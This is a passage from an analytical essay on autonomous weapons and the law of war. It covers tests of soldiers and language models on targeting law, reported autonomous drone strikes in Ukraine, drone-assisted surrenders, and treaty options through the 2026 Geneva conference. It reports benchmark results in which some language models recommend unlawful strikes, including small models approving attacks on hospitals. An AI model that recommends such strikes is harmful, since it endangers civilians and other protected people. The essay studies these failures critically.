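This seems right as an argument about what engineers should program. A target profile meant to embody justice would reflect the opinion of the government that paid for it. The argument is much weaker when applied to an officer deciding whether to launch. McMahan advises anyone who wants to respect individual rights to decline the law's permission to take part in an unjust war, and to obey its prohibitions on killing civilians and prisoners in all but the most extreme circumstances. Engineers can try to build the prohibitions into a machine, but the people who would launch it still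 have to decide whether to decline the permission.

Walzer has dismissed this kind of advice, writing in a passage McMahan quotes that a theory of war based on individual responsibility is "not going to do any work on the ground". The complaint is fair for a scout about to fire, who can hardly investigate the origins of the war first, but less so for an officer with a week to plan a strike. The law does not settle whether her war is just, but she has more opportunity than the scout to look for an answer elsewhere, and less excuse for treating the machine's obedience to the law as a substitute for one.

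## How well machines and soldiers apply status rules in practice

An officer who relies on a weapon to apply the law needs to know how often it will get the law wrong. Arkin and Heller expect machines to become better than soldiers at telling lawful targets from protected people, while Asaro thinks the hard cases need a human interpreter. Researchers could test much of this by showing soldiers and machines the same scenes, such as a chaplain in uniform or a fighter in civilian clothes, and counting the mistakes. No such test appears to be public, nor does any test of whether a machine can recognise a soldier who is surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. Armies may have tested these things in secret, but secret results won't persuade anyone who doubts that the machines work.

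Published tests of machine vision tend not to cover legal status. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) measures how well ready-made software detects objects in new military footage, including some that are small or partly hidden. It uses only two classes, people and vehicles, and groups tanks with buses so that it can include programs trained on civilian images. A program could therefore get every answer right without being able to tell a soldier from a farmer. *ATRACT* (2026), a project on drones that support casualty triage, comes closer to the problem of recognizing the wounded. But a medic's drone is used to find people who need treatment, not to judge whether a man lying still is about to shoot.

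The US Department of Defense has no specific requirement that its targeting software recognise aid workers, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The department's testing does not cover protective emblems such as the red cross, which also seem to be missing from the images that developers use for training. The red cross should be the easiest protection for a machine to recognise because it is designed to be seen, and software could probably learn to recognise the emblems without much trouble. The gap counts against the claim that machines already meet the soldier's standard, but not against Arkin's weaker claim that they could.

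### Eighty-one cadets

Researchers have tested people more carefully than machines. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes 2024 experiments with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner covering a patrol by remote control from a shelter 500 metres away. In each of twelve short clips, a stranger appeared and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. Only some of the strangers wore uniform. Civilians in the area carried weapons, so a cadet could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

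*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, defines the right answer as whatever the law and the rules of engagement required. That meant shooting the people with guns and sparing the people with cameras and phones. The task therefore resembles the case of the villager with a rifle more than that of the conscript in uniform.

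The 54 cadets who saw clear footage made the right decision 77.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.4 per cent for the 27 who saw darker, blurred footage. Most of the mistakes came from the series with the camera, which had an unusual shape. Some clips also carried labels that imitated the output of recognition software, and some of these labels were deliberately wrong. When the label was wrong in the clear footage, a cadet had an estimated chance of about 94 per cent of deciding correctly about a uniformed stranger with a rifle, and 32 per cent if the stranger had the camera. Cadets usually felt sure of their decisions even when mistaken, and they felt surer in the blurred round than in the clear one.

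These results support the view that machines need only perform as well as soldiers, because they suggest that the human standard is not very high. The cadets got more than a fifth of the clear clips wrong even though they were in a quiet room and not under fire. But the results cover only the human side of the comparison, because the researchers added the labels to the clips themselves and did not test any recognition software. The researchers also chose the odd camera because unfamiliar objects are hard for software as well as for people.

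The results are also discouraging for Asaro's alternative, in which a machine advises and a person decides. The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be unreliable, which may be why the cadets ignored them. Soldiers who had used a good system for months might trust it more. Only four of the 81 cadets had any combat experience, so the figures do not show how veterans, or anyone under fire, would perform.

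### Language models and the law

The people who choose a loitering munition's targets might consult a language model, though the munition itself probably doesn't. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) report in *Testing the Limits* that language models helped to identify and rank targets in the American war with Iran this year. Knowledge of the law matters at that stage, when officers draw up target lists and rules.

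The models do well on simple questions about the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and official ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three options. Even the better models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning.

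A high score here shows that a model knows the rule, but not that it can apply it. One question describes a target whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option restates the rule that the expected harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The model does not have to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would need to know.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, come closer to applying the law. They built 136 scenarios from real wars since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. The scenarios contained legal problems such as human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. The share of legally compliant recommendations varied a great deal with the kind of model:

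| Models tested in January and February 2026 | Compliant recommendations |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0 to 92.0 per cent |
| Three large open models | 75.6 to 82.2 per cent |
| Three small models that can run on a laptop | 31.0 to 38.5 per cent |

When the researchers compressed the small models to save memory and time, compliance fell further, in one case to 7.5 per cent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The leading models mostly made subtler errors, for example when weighing civilian harm against several military aims at once.

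Li and colleagues also recorded how often each model mentioned the legal constraints that applied. Models that mentioned more of them broke fewer, and the researchers infer that most breaches came from failing to recognise that a rule was relevant. This fits Asaro's claim that the difficulty lies in interpreting situations, but the best model mentioned about 90 per cent of the constraints, which counts against his suggestion that computers cannot interpret situations at all. The difficulty seems to shrink as models improve, and newer models may already do better than these. The results are more worrying for a weapon that has lost contact with its base and must rely on the software it carries.

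The scores deserve some caution. Three military lawyers wrote the checklists, but three of the nine language models under test applied them. Li and colleagues compared the models with one another and not with officers, so a score of 92 per cent could be better or worse than a competent staff officer would manage in the same scenarios.

Results from other tests are worse, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* put three older models in charge of forces in 90 simulated conflicts. All three models attacked some civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on human rights law, which Eggert would like to play a larger part in war, using realistic scenarios annotated by practitioners. Overall scores ranged from 0.34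 to 0.58 out of 1.

Shoker and Dorsey object that tests like these show little about targeting in a real headquarters. Officers there work under time pressure and in a hierarchy, and may defer to a confident answer. A model that does well alone may do badly when a tired captain has to review thousands of its suggestions. They are surely right that armies should test the people and the software together. The Australian experiment is a small example of such a test, and neither enthusiasts nor critics had expected its result.

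### Attacks without an operator

Reports of weapons that choose their own targets have become more specific in 2026, but they remain few and hard to check. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a June *New Scientist* article in which a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry said that, two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had tested drones that would destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the test took place near the contested town of Chasiv Yar and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The journal treats the report as unconfirmed. If true, it was the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat.

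A weapon that attacks anything in an area doesn't apply the status rules, so whoever launches it has to make sure in advance that only lawful targets are there. *Autonomous Lethal Drones / Autonóm, halálos drónok*, a legal commentary by geopolemic, argues that this may be possible because long stretches of the front are practically empty of civilians. If the operators had satisfied themselves that no civilians were present, the drones would not have needed to tell civilians from soldiers. This is Wood's account of distinction in practice, with the commander doing the distinguishing. But checking for civilians would not protect a Russian soldier in the area who was surrendering or wounded, and public reports don't indicate whether there was one.

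The other case involves civilians. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia while apparently trying to reach a petrol station, and the debris killed three people. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe artificial intelligence chose the final target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) adds that the investigators found readable object-recognition software on board.

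The investigators belong to one side of the war, though their physical evidence is better than an anonymous recollection. Even if they are right, the deaths do not show that the software mistook civilians for soldiers. It seems to have picked out an object, and the people died because the drone crashed near them, which could also have happened with a human pilot. The case does show that at least one army may be willing to let software finish an attack in a city, where few of the conditions that Arkin and Wood attach to such weapons would hold.

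### Surrendering to a drone

Surrenders to drones are much better documented, mostly by Ukrainian units that like to publish their successes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* that drone crews helped more than a hundred Russian soldiers surrender in the winter of 2025–26. In December, one crew noticed a house where a man had put signs in the windows asking to be taken prisoner. The operator passed on instructions, and soldiers later collected him.

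Other soldiers signaled surrender in other ways. bne IntelliNews' *Turkmen soldier fighting for Russians surrenders to Ukrainian drone* (2026) describes a 45-year-old from Turkmenistan who waved a white flag at a drone after its crew had found him with a thermal camera. Militarnyi's *Russian Soldier Surrenders to Ukrainian FPV Drone* describes a soldier who saw an attack drone coming, threw away his weapon and signaled that he was giving up. The crew guided him out of a tree line while a second drone tracked him. This real case resembles the earlier example of the man by the tree line.

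In the hardest of these cases, which Militarnyi reports in *Russian Soldier Surrenders to FPV Drone Operated by Ukraine's 31st Brigade*, a Ukrainian drone crew had orders to attack two Russian soldiers, one in a building and one in a basement. Another unit killed the first. A drone strike wounded the second, and when the crew flew back, he made hand signals that they took as an offer to surrender, which they accepted. A machine on that second flight with orders to attack anyone in Russian uniform would have killed him. Wood's limit on repeat strikes is meant to prevent this.

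Ukrainian forces have also used robots to demand surrender. In July 2025, a drone and a ground robot attacked a Russian trench, and the robot then broadcast a message telling the soldiers to surrender or die. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that seventeen Russians came out with their hands up and followed a drone to the Ukrainian soldiers who took them prisoner.

People controlled the drones or robots in all of these cases, so the cases are evidence that human judgment can work at a distance. Operators understood a flag, a gesture and a written notice, and a program that looked only for raised hands would have missed the notice. But much of what the operators knew about these men came through a camera, and a machine with the same camera would have much of the same information. That makes it harder to argue that only a soldier on the spot could interpret it.

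The published cases also leave out the failures. Nobody has counted the soldiers who tried to surrender to a drone and died because its operator misread them, didn't see them or didn't care. Without that number, a hundred successes aren't enough to calculate the success rate a machine would have to match.

Some operators recognize a surrender and attack because of it, and better recognition would only make such attacks easier. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* reports Ukrainian forces' claim that a Russian drone dropped an explosive on a Russian soldier who was surrendering in Zaporizhzhia region. ArmyInform's *Russians attempted to kill their own soldiers who decided to surrender* (2026) relies on video and a prisoner's testimony to describe a similar attack, in which Russian forces used drones and artillery against two men.

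### Soldiers who know the rule

Soldiers' breaches of the law often have little to do with misidentifying the target. Ukraine's military accused Russian troops of surrounding a house in 2024 and shooting five Ukrainian soldiers who came out to surrender, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine says five soldiers trying to surrender executed by Russian military* (2024). In 2011, the British marine Alexander Blackman shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner and told his comrades that he had broken the Geneva Convention. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite that case and an official Australian inquiry that reported in 2020. The inquiry found credible evidence that 25 Australian personnel were involved in unlawfully killing 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan, but stressed that the great majority of the special forces soldiers who served there behaved honourably.

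These killings differ from the typical failure that Li and colleagues found in language models, which tended to obey the rules they noticed. Blackman saw the rule and broke it. A machine would not have shot that prisoner out of anger, which is the sort of gain Arkin has in mind. But that gain depends on the people in charge wanting the law kept, as Blackman's superiors presumably did. An army that tolerates the shooting of prisoners can set its machines to allow it, and no reluctant soldier would be there to refuse.

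Arkin's main evidence about ordinary soldiers was the US Army's survey of their conduct towards noncombatants. In August and September 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq answered it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Fewer than half said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, and those who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a noncombatant. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*.

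The stress behind some of this persisted. When the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team surveyed soldiers in Iraq again in late 2007, 17.9 per cent screened positive for acute stress, depression or anxiety, about the same as in earlier years.

The 2006 survey is a poor baseline for autonomous weapons. It is twenty years old, it covers troops on long tours among a hostile population, and people tend to under-report their own misconduct. More importantly, it measured beatings, property damage and attitudes, not how often soldiers shot the wrong person. A loitering munition does not search houses or guard detainees, so it cannot improve on soldiers' conduct there. The survey does support Arkin's point that stress makes people behave worse. The cadets' results are more useful for judging whether machines could distinguish targets as well as soldiers, even though the cadets were tested in a quiet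 room.

### Mistakes that people and software share

In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The attackers had watched him load what they believed were explosives into a car, but the containers held water. An article in Just Security compares the strike to an Israeli one in Lebanon in 2023, which killed a grandmother and three granddaughters whose family had also been handling jugs of water. The article suggests that software trained to look for car bombs may have flagged both cars, though outsiders cannot know. The Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias in the Kabul strike, a failing that Arkin hoped machines would avoid. Software can make a very similar error if its training examples come from an older war.

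Human and machine error are just as hard to separate in a more recent case. On 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, after the attackers mistook it for a base. An internal American report attributed the strike to human error, not the technology. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* replies that the two may not be separable, since targeting software shapes what people see and how they decide.

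The pace of such campaigns limits how much judgment people can exercise. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and that software helped produce and rank those targets. They also cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to approve a target from a list of 37,000. A person can check very little in 20 seconds, and cannot do the interpreting that Asaro thinks the law requires. The judgment view supports human control only where people have the time and information to use their judgment.

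Defenders of the software say it makes strikes more precise and so saves civilians. Shoker and Dorsey find the public evidence for this poor. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days. That total can't show whether the software increased or reduced civilian deaths, because nobody has published a credible estimate of how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without it.

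## Whether machines should have their own rules

McMahan accepts a law that permits wrongful killing because he expects any stricter law to have worse results, but his prediction is about wars between human soldiers. Machines could change those results even if they applied the status rules without mistakes. The rules protect civilians only while soldiers are willing to wear uniforms, and the amount of wrongful killing the rules permit depends on how many soldiers an army can find and kill.

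### Reasons to take off the uniform

If a munition identifies targets by uniform, the conscript at the depot can hide from it by sleeping in a tracksuit. This works better the more strictly the munition follows the law, because a fully compliant one would never attack a person who looked like a civilian. A munition that fired at anyone near the depot would kill him whatever he wore.

A storeman who sleeps out of uniform might not be breaking the law. Additional Protocol I forbids a soldier to kill, injure or capture an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, and requires him to distinguish himself from civilians while he is attacking or preparing to attack. A sleeping storeman is probably doing none of these things. He remains a lawful target, but a machine that relies on uniforms can't identify him as one.

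Once the attackers notice that the men around the depots have stopped wearing uniforms, they can let the men go, send people to look more closely, or widen the target profile to cover men who unload lorries or sleep near ammunition. A wider profile would endanger civilians, and the Protocol's presumption of civilian status ought to rule out most such profiles. But American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan suggest what an army may do when its enemies wear no uniform. Drone crews attacked groups of men whose names they did not know, because the men's behaviour matched patterns that analysts associated with terrorism. Brehm notes in her paper for Article 36 that critics thought these behavioural categories weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age". People flew those drones and decided when to fire, so the strikes are evidence about targeting by behaviour, not about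 autonomous weapons.

There is less evidence that soldiers would switch to civilian clothes. Armies do adapt their dress to new weapons. The British gave up red coats for khaki as rifles became more accurate, and the French infantry who marched to war in red trousers in 1914 were wearing a duller blue a year later. But khaki hides a soldier without making him look like a civilian. In Ukraine, both armies still fight mostly in uniform after years of attacks by piloted drones. A soldier in civilian clothes risks being shot at by his own side and, if captured, losing prisoner-of-war status.

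The Ukrainian front is a poor test of the depot example, however, because so few civilians live near the fighting that a tracksuit would hide nobody. In a town thirty kilometres back, where civilians still live, the conscript could pass for a local if he was in his own country, but an invading soldier would usually find that harder. The effect would therefore probably be strongest among defenders, and it would endanger their own civilians. Someone like McMahan's Polish volunteer would have to accept a much greater risk to keep drawing fire away from civilians.

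### Killing that is cheap and constant

The laws of war set no limit on the number of enemy soldiers an army may kill. In practice, the number has been limited because riflemen miss, patrols are dangerous, and gun crews need sleep.

Suppose an army has 20,000 men in depots, kitchens and workshops behind its lines, and raids and shelling kill 20 of them a week, or about 1,000 a year. If loitering munitions killed 20 a day instead, they would kill 7,300 in a year, more than a third of the men. Each death would be as lawful as before. If the men were defending their country, a revisionist would count every death as wrongful in both cases, so the rule that permits these killings would now permit 7,300 wrongful deaths a year instead of about 1,000. The case for tolerating the rule weakens as that number rises, unless a stricter rule would also do more harm than it used to.

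The law has never depended on killing being rare. Armies in the First World War killed millions of soldiers with shells and machine guns under rules much like today's. But men who had rotated out of the line were fairly safe, and munitions that circle all night would take away much of that safety. Easier killing might also end some wars sooner. Nobody can measure either effect yet, because armies have not used these weapons widely enough. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claim that drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, but not on a large scale. The pace of the American campaign in Iran suggests that software can speed up targeting, but the figure of 13,000 is for targets, not deaths.

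The legal scholar Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, argues that autonomous weapons would also weaken the moral restraint of the people who use them. He relies on a 1973 essay by Herbert Kelman about massacres that governments sanction. Kelman thought that people lose their restraint when an authority makes the decision for them, when the work becomes routine and when they stop seeing their victims as individuals. Güneysu expects operators to treat a successful machine as an authority and its kills as numbers. He adds that military ethics consists partly of habits that soldiers acquire by practice, so soldiers who no longer make decisions about killing will slowly lose the ability to make them well.

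Güneysu argues his case without measurements, and his comparison with the Nazi bureaucracy goes too far, since most of that bureaucracy's victims were people whom no rule of war allowed anyone to attack. The Australian cadets seem to have ignored the labels on their screens, but a single experiment cannot detect habits that would take years to form.

### Four possible rules

If these effects are real, the concession gives lawmakers a reason to consider new rules for machines. The reasons for treating both sides alike still apply, so any new rule has to be the same for both. It will achieve little unless the unjust side mostly follows it. An aggressor is more likely to comply if it can do so without admitting that its cause is unjust, if it can still hope to win, and if the enemy can detect a breach.

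| Rule | May the munition kill the sleeping conscript? | Reason to take off the uniform | Limit on the number of soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same law for all weapons | Yes | Strong | None |
| The same law, with required human judgment | Yes, within limits that an officer sets | Strong wherever the weapon is active | Whatever the officer sets |
| A ban on autonomous attacks on people | No, though a strike on the depot may kill him | About the same as today | What people can find and approve |
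| A stricter standard based on individual rights | Only if he poses a threat that capture could not stop | Weak while he is off duty | Few attacks would be lawful |

### The same law for all weapons

Applying existing law to machines, without adding new rules, follows from the view that an army may use a machine that obeys the law as well as a soldier does. According to ThePrint, Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough. Russia gave its reasons at a meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and thought the weapons could reduce the harm of war.

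An unjust side would follow this rule about as well as it follows the present law, because the rule adds no new requirements. Existing law already restrains some uses of these weapons by forbidding indiscriminate attacks. But it does nothing about the two effects above, which machines that obey the law would cause.

### The same law with required human judgment

States have worked longest on this option, in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. The option rests on the view that applying the status rules requires human judgment. A working paper by 44 states (United Nations, 2025) describes the group's draft as a "two-tier" approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest.

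The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025, draft of 18 December) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should have a person in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon may make on its own. The draft also says that nobody should field a weapon that can significantly change its own mission settings, and that users should be able to switch a weapon off in time or rely on it to disable itself.

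The limit on the number of attacks directly affects the scale of killing, but its stated purpose is to let users anticipate and control the weapon's effects. An officer who expects and wants her munitions to kill 500 sleeping soldiers has anticipated those effects.

An aggressor could also meet the requirement easily, because so much depends on what counts as "appropriate". Russia wants each state to decide for itself how to exercise control. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Outsiders also cannot tell from a munition's wreckage how carefully an officer thought before launching it.

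In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for the draft to explicitly ban systems that inherently lack human control. It also objected that the drafters had deleted a requirement for the weapons' effects to be predictable and explainable to their users. By the summer, the draft again included similar language, but it no longer limited the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

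The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its Dutch chair called the agreed text a "monumental result", while Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the chair, the key phrase had become "control and human judgment". In that wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! commentary on the report, asks in its subtitle whether this was "Consensus Without Agreement".

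Güneysu doubts that any human control would help. He points out that several people usually watched the video during signature strikes, yet the strikes still had a terrible humanitarian record. He expects an operator supervising a faster weapon to notice a mistake too late. This is a serious objection to relying on an operator to stop the weapon, but a weaker one to limits that a person sets before launch. Restricting a munition to twenty minutes over an empty ridge, for example, doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly.

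The United States has a similar requirement in its policy, though it opposes a binding treaty. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles, but only if they target objects rather than people. It therefore allows autonomous munitions that target people if senior officials approve them, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case.

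A policy like this binds only the state that adopts it, and a later defence secretary can rewrite it. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the department's definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Meanwhile, the department is expanding its use of these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials have deadlines for their work on a new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October.

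### A ban on autonomous attacks on people

The ICRC considers the experts' draft a good basis for negotiation but thinks it has a serious gap. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and on any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way.

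The ICRC gives three main reasons for opposing autonomous attacks on people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such attacks would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. It expects police and other security forces to start using the weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. And it fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire them. The ICRC also wants to restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, because other objects can change their use. For example, a bus that carried troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

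These reasons come mainly from the view that status rules need human judgment. But people who regard the rules of war as an agreement between human soldiers can also support the ban, and revisionists can support it as a convention that prevents wrongful deaths. The ban would remove any new reason for the conscript to take off his uniform, since only people could choose to attack him. The number of deaths would again depend partly on how many targets people can find and approve. There may still be many deaths, because an operator can approve a target in seconds.

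The rule is simple, and either side could keep it without conceding anything about its own cause. Brehm cites several older rules that distinguish between attacks on people and attacks on objects, such as the bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers. These rules have a mixed record. Russia, China and the United States have all accepted the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and states seem to have kept it, perhaps because no army badly needed such a weapon.

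Landmines are a closer comparison, since the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines them in almost the same words as the ICRC's proposal. Most countries joined, and the trade in these mines nearly stopped. But Russia, China and the United States stayed out, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack, and Ukraine announced that it would leave too. All six moved to give up a rule that limited how they could defend themselves but did not bind Russia.

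A ban on autonomous attacks would be under similar strain, and breaches would be harder to prove. The same drone can fly with or without a pilot, and the difference may be a software setting. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to search the wreckage to find out who or what had chosen the target, and the result was still open to dispute. Armies also have a strong reason to cheat, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link to its pilot, and an autonomous drone doesn't need that link. An aggressor losing its drones to jamming would probably break the ban, and a defender in the same position might break it first.

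Brehm supports a ban but thinks it is not enough, because many of her objections also apply to autonomous attacks on objects. The ICRC partly addresses this by proposing limits on those attacks too.

### A stricter standard based on individual rights

The remaining option assumes that the law's generous permission to kill was meant for human beings. One of Eggert's proposals, a rule based on liability, would not restrain an unjust side that believed its cause was just.

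Under a rule about threats, a machine could kill a soldier only if he endangered someone and capture would not stop him. A soldier asleep in his uniform would be safer from the machine, so he would have less reason to dress as a civilian. But an aggressor could easily count a soldier as a danger because he might fight next week, and nobody outside its headquarters could check whether capture had been possible. The rule might prevent more wrongful deaths than any of the other rules except a ban if a government wanted to honour it, but otherwise it would add little to the present law.

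Eggert would give a larger role to human rights law, which would go further. If soldiers could use force only as a last resort, as police must, very few autonomous attacks on people would be allowed, and the standard would amount to the ICRC's ban. The experts' draft, by contrast, holds autonomous weapons almost entirely to the existing law of armed conflict, and it comes closest to deep morality in its mention of "ethical considerations".

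### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text and 130 supported a binding treaty in some form, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report left out much of the group's progress, but called it a sufficient foundation for a treaty. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for negotiations to begin. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

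The decision was up to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, and the chair of the responsible committee, Elmer Schialer of Peru, had drafted a mandate for a new protocol by 2028.

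Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two European diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

The final night went badly for supporters of a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants such a treaty. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

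The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it might be seen as falling short. Another expert group will report in 2028. It must also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block anything stronger than a guideline. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also attributes the weak outcome to opposition from big arms producers.

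Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as others did with landmines. That would free them from the veto and let them adopt the ICRC's ban. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. A revisionist would see this as a serious weakness, because a rule that only defenders accept would restrain those with the best moral claim to use the weapons and leave aggressors unrestrained. The treaty might still be worth having if it made such weapons as disreputable as poison gas, which most governments now avoid even when they would gain by using it.
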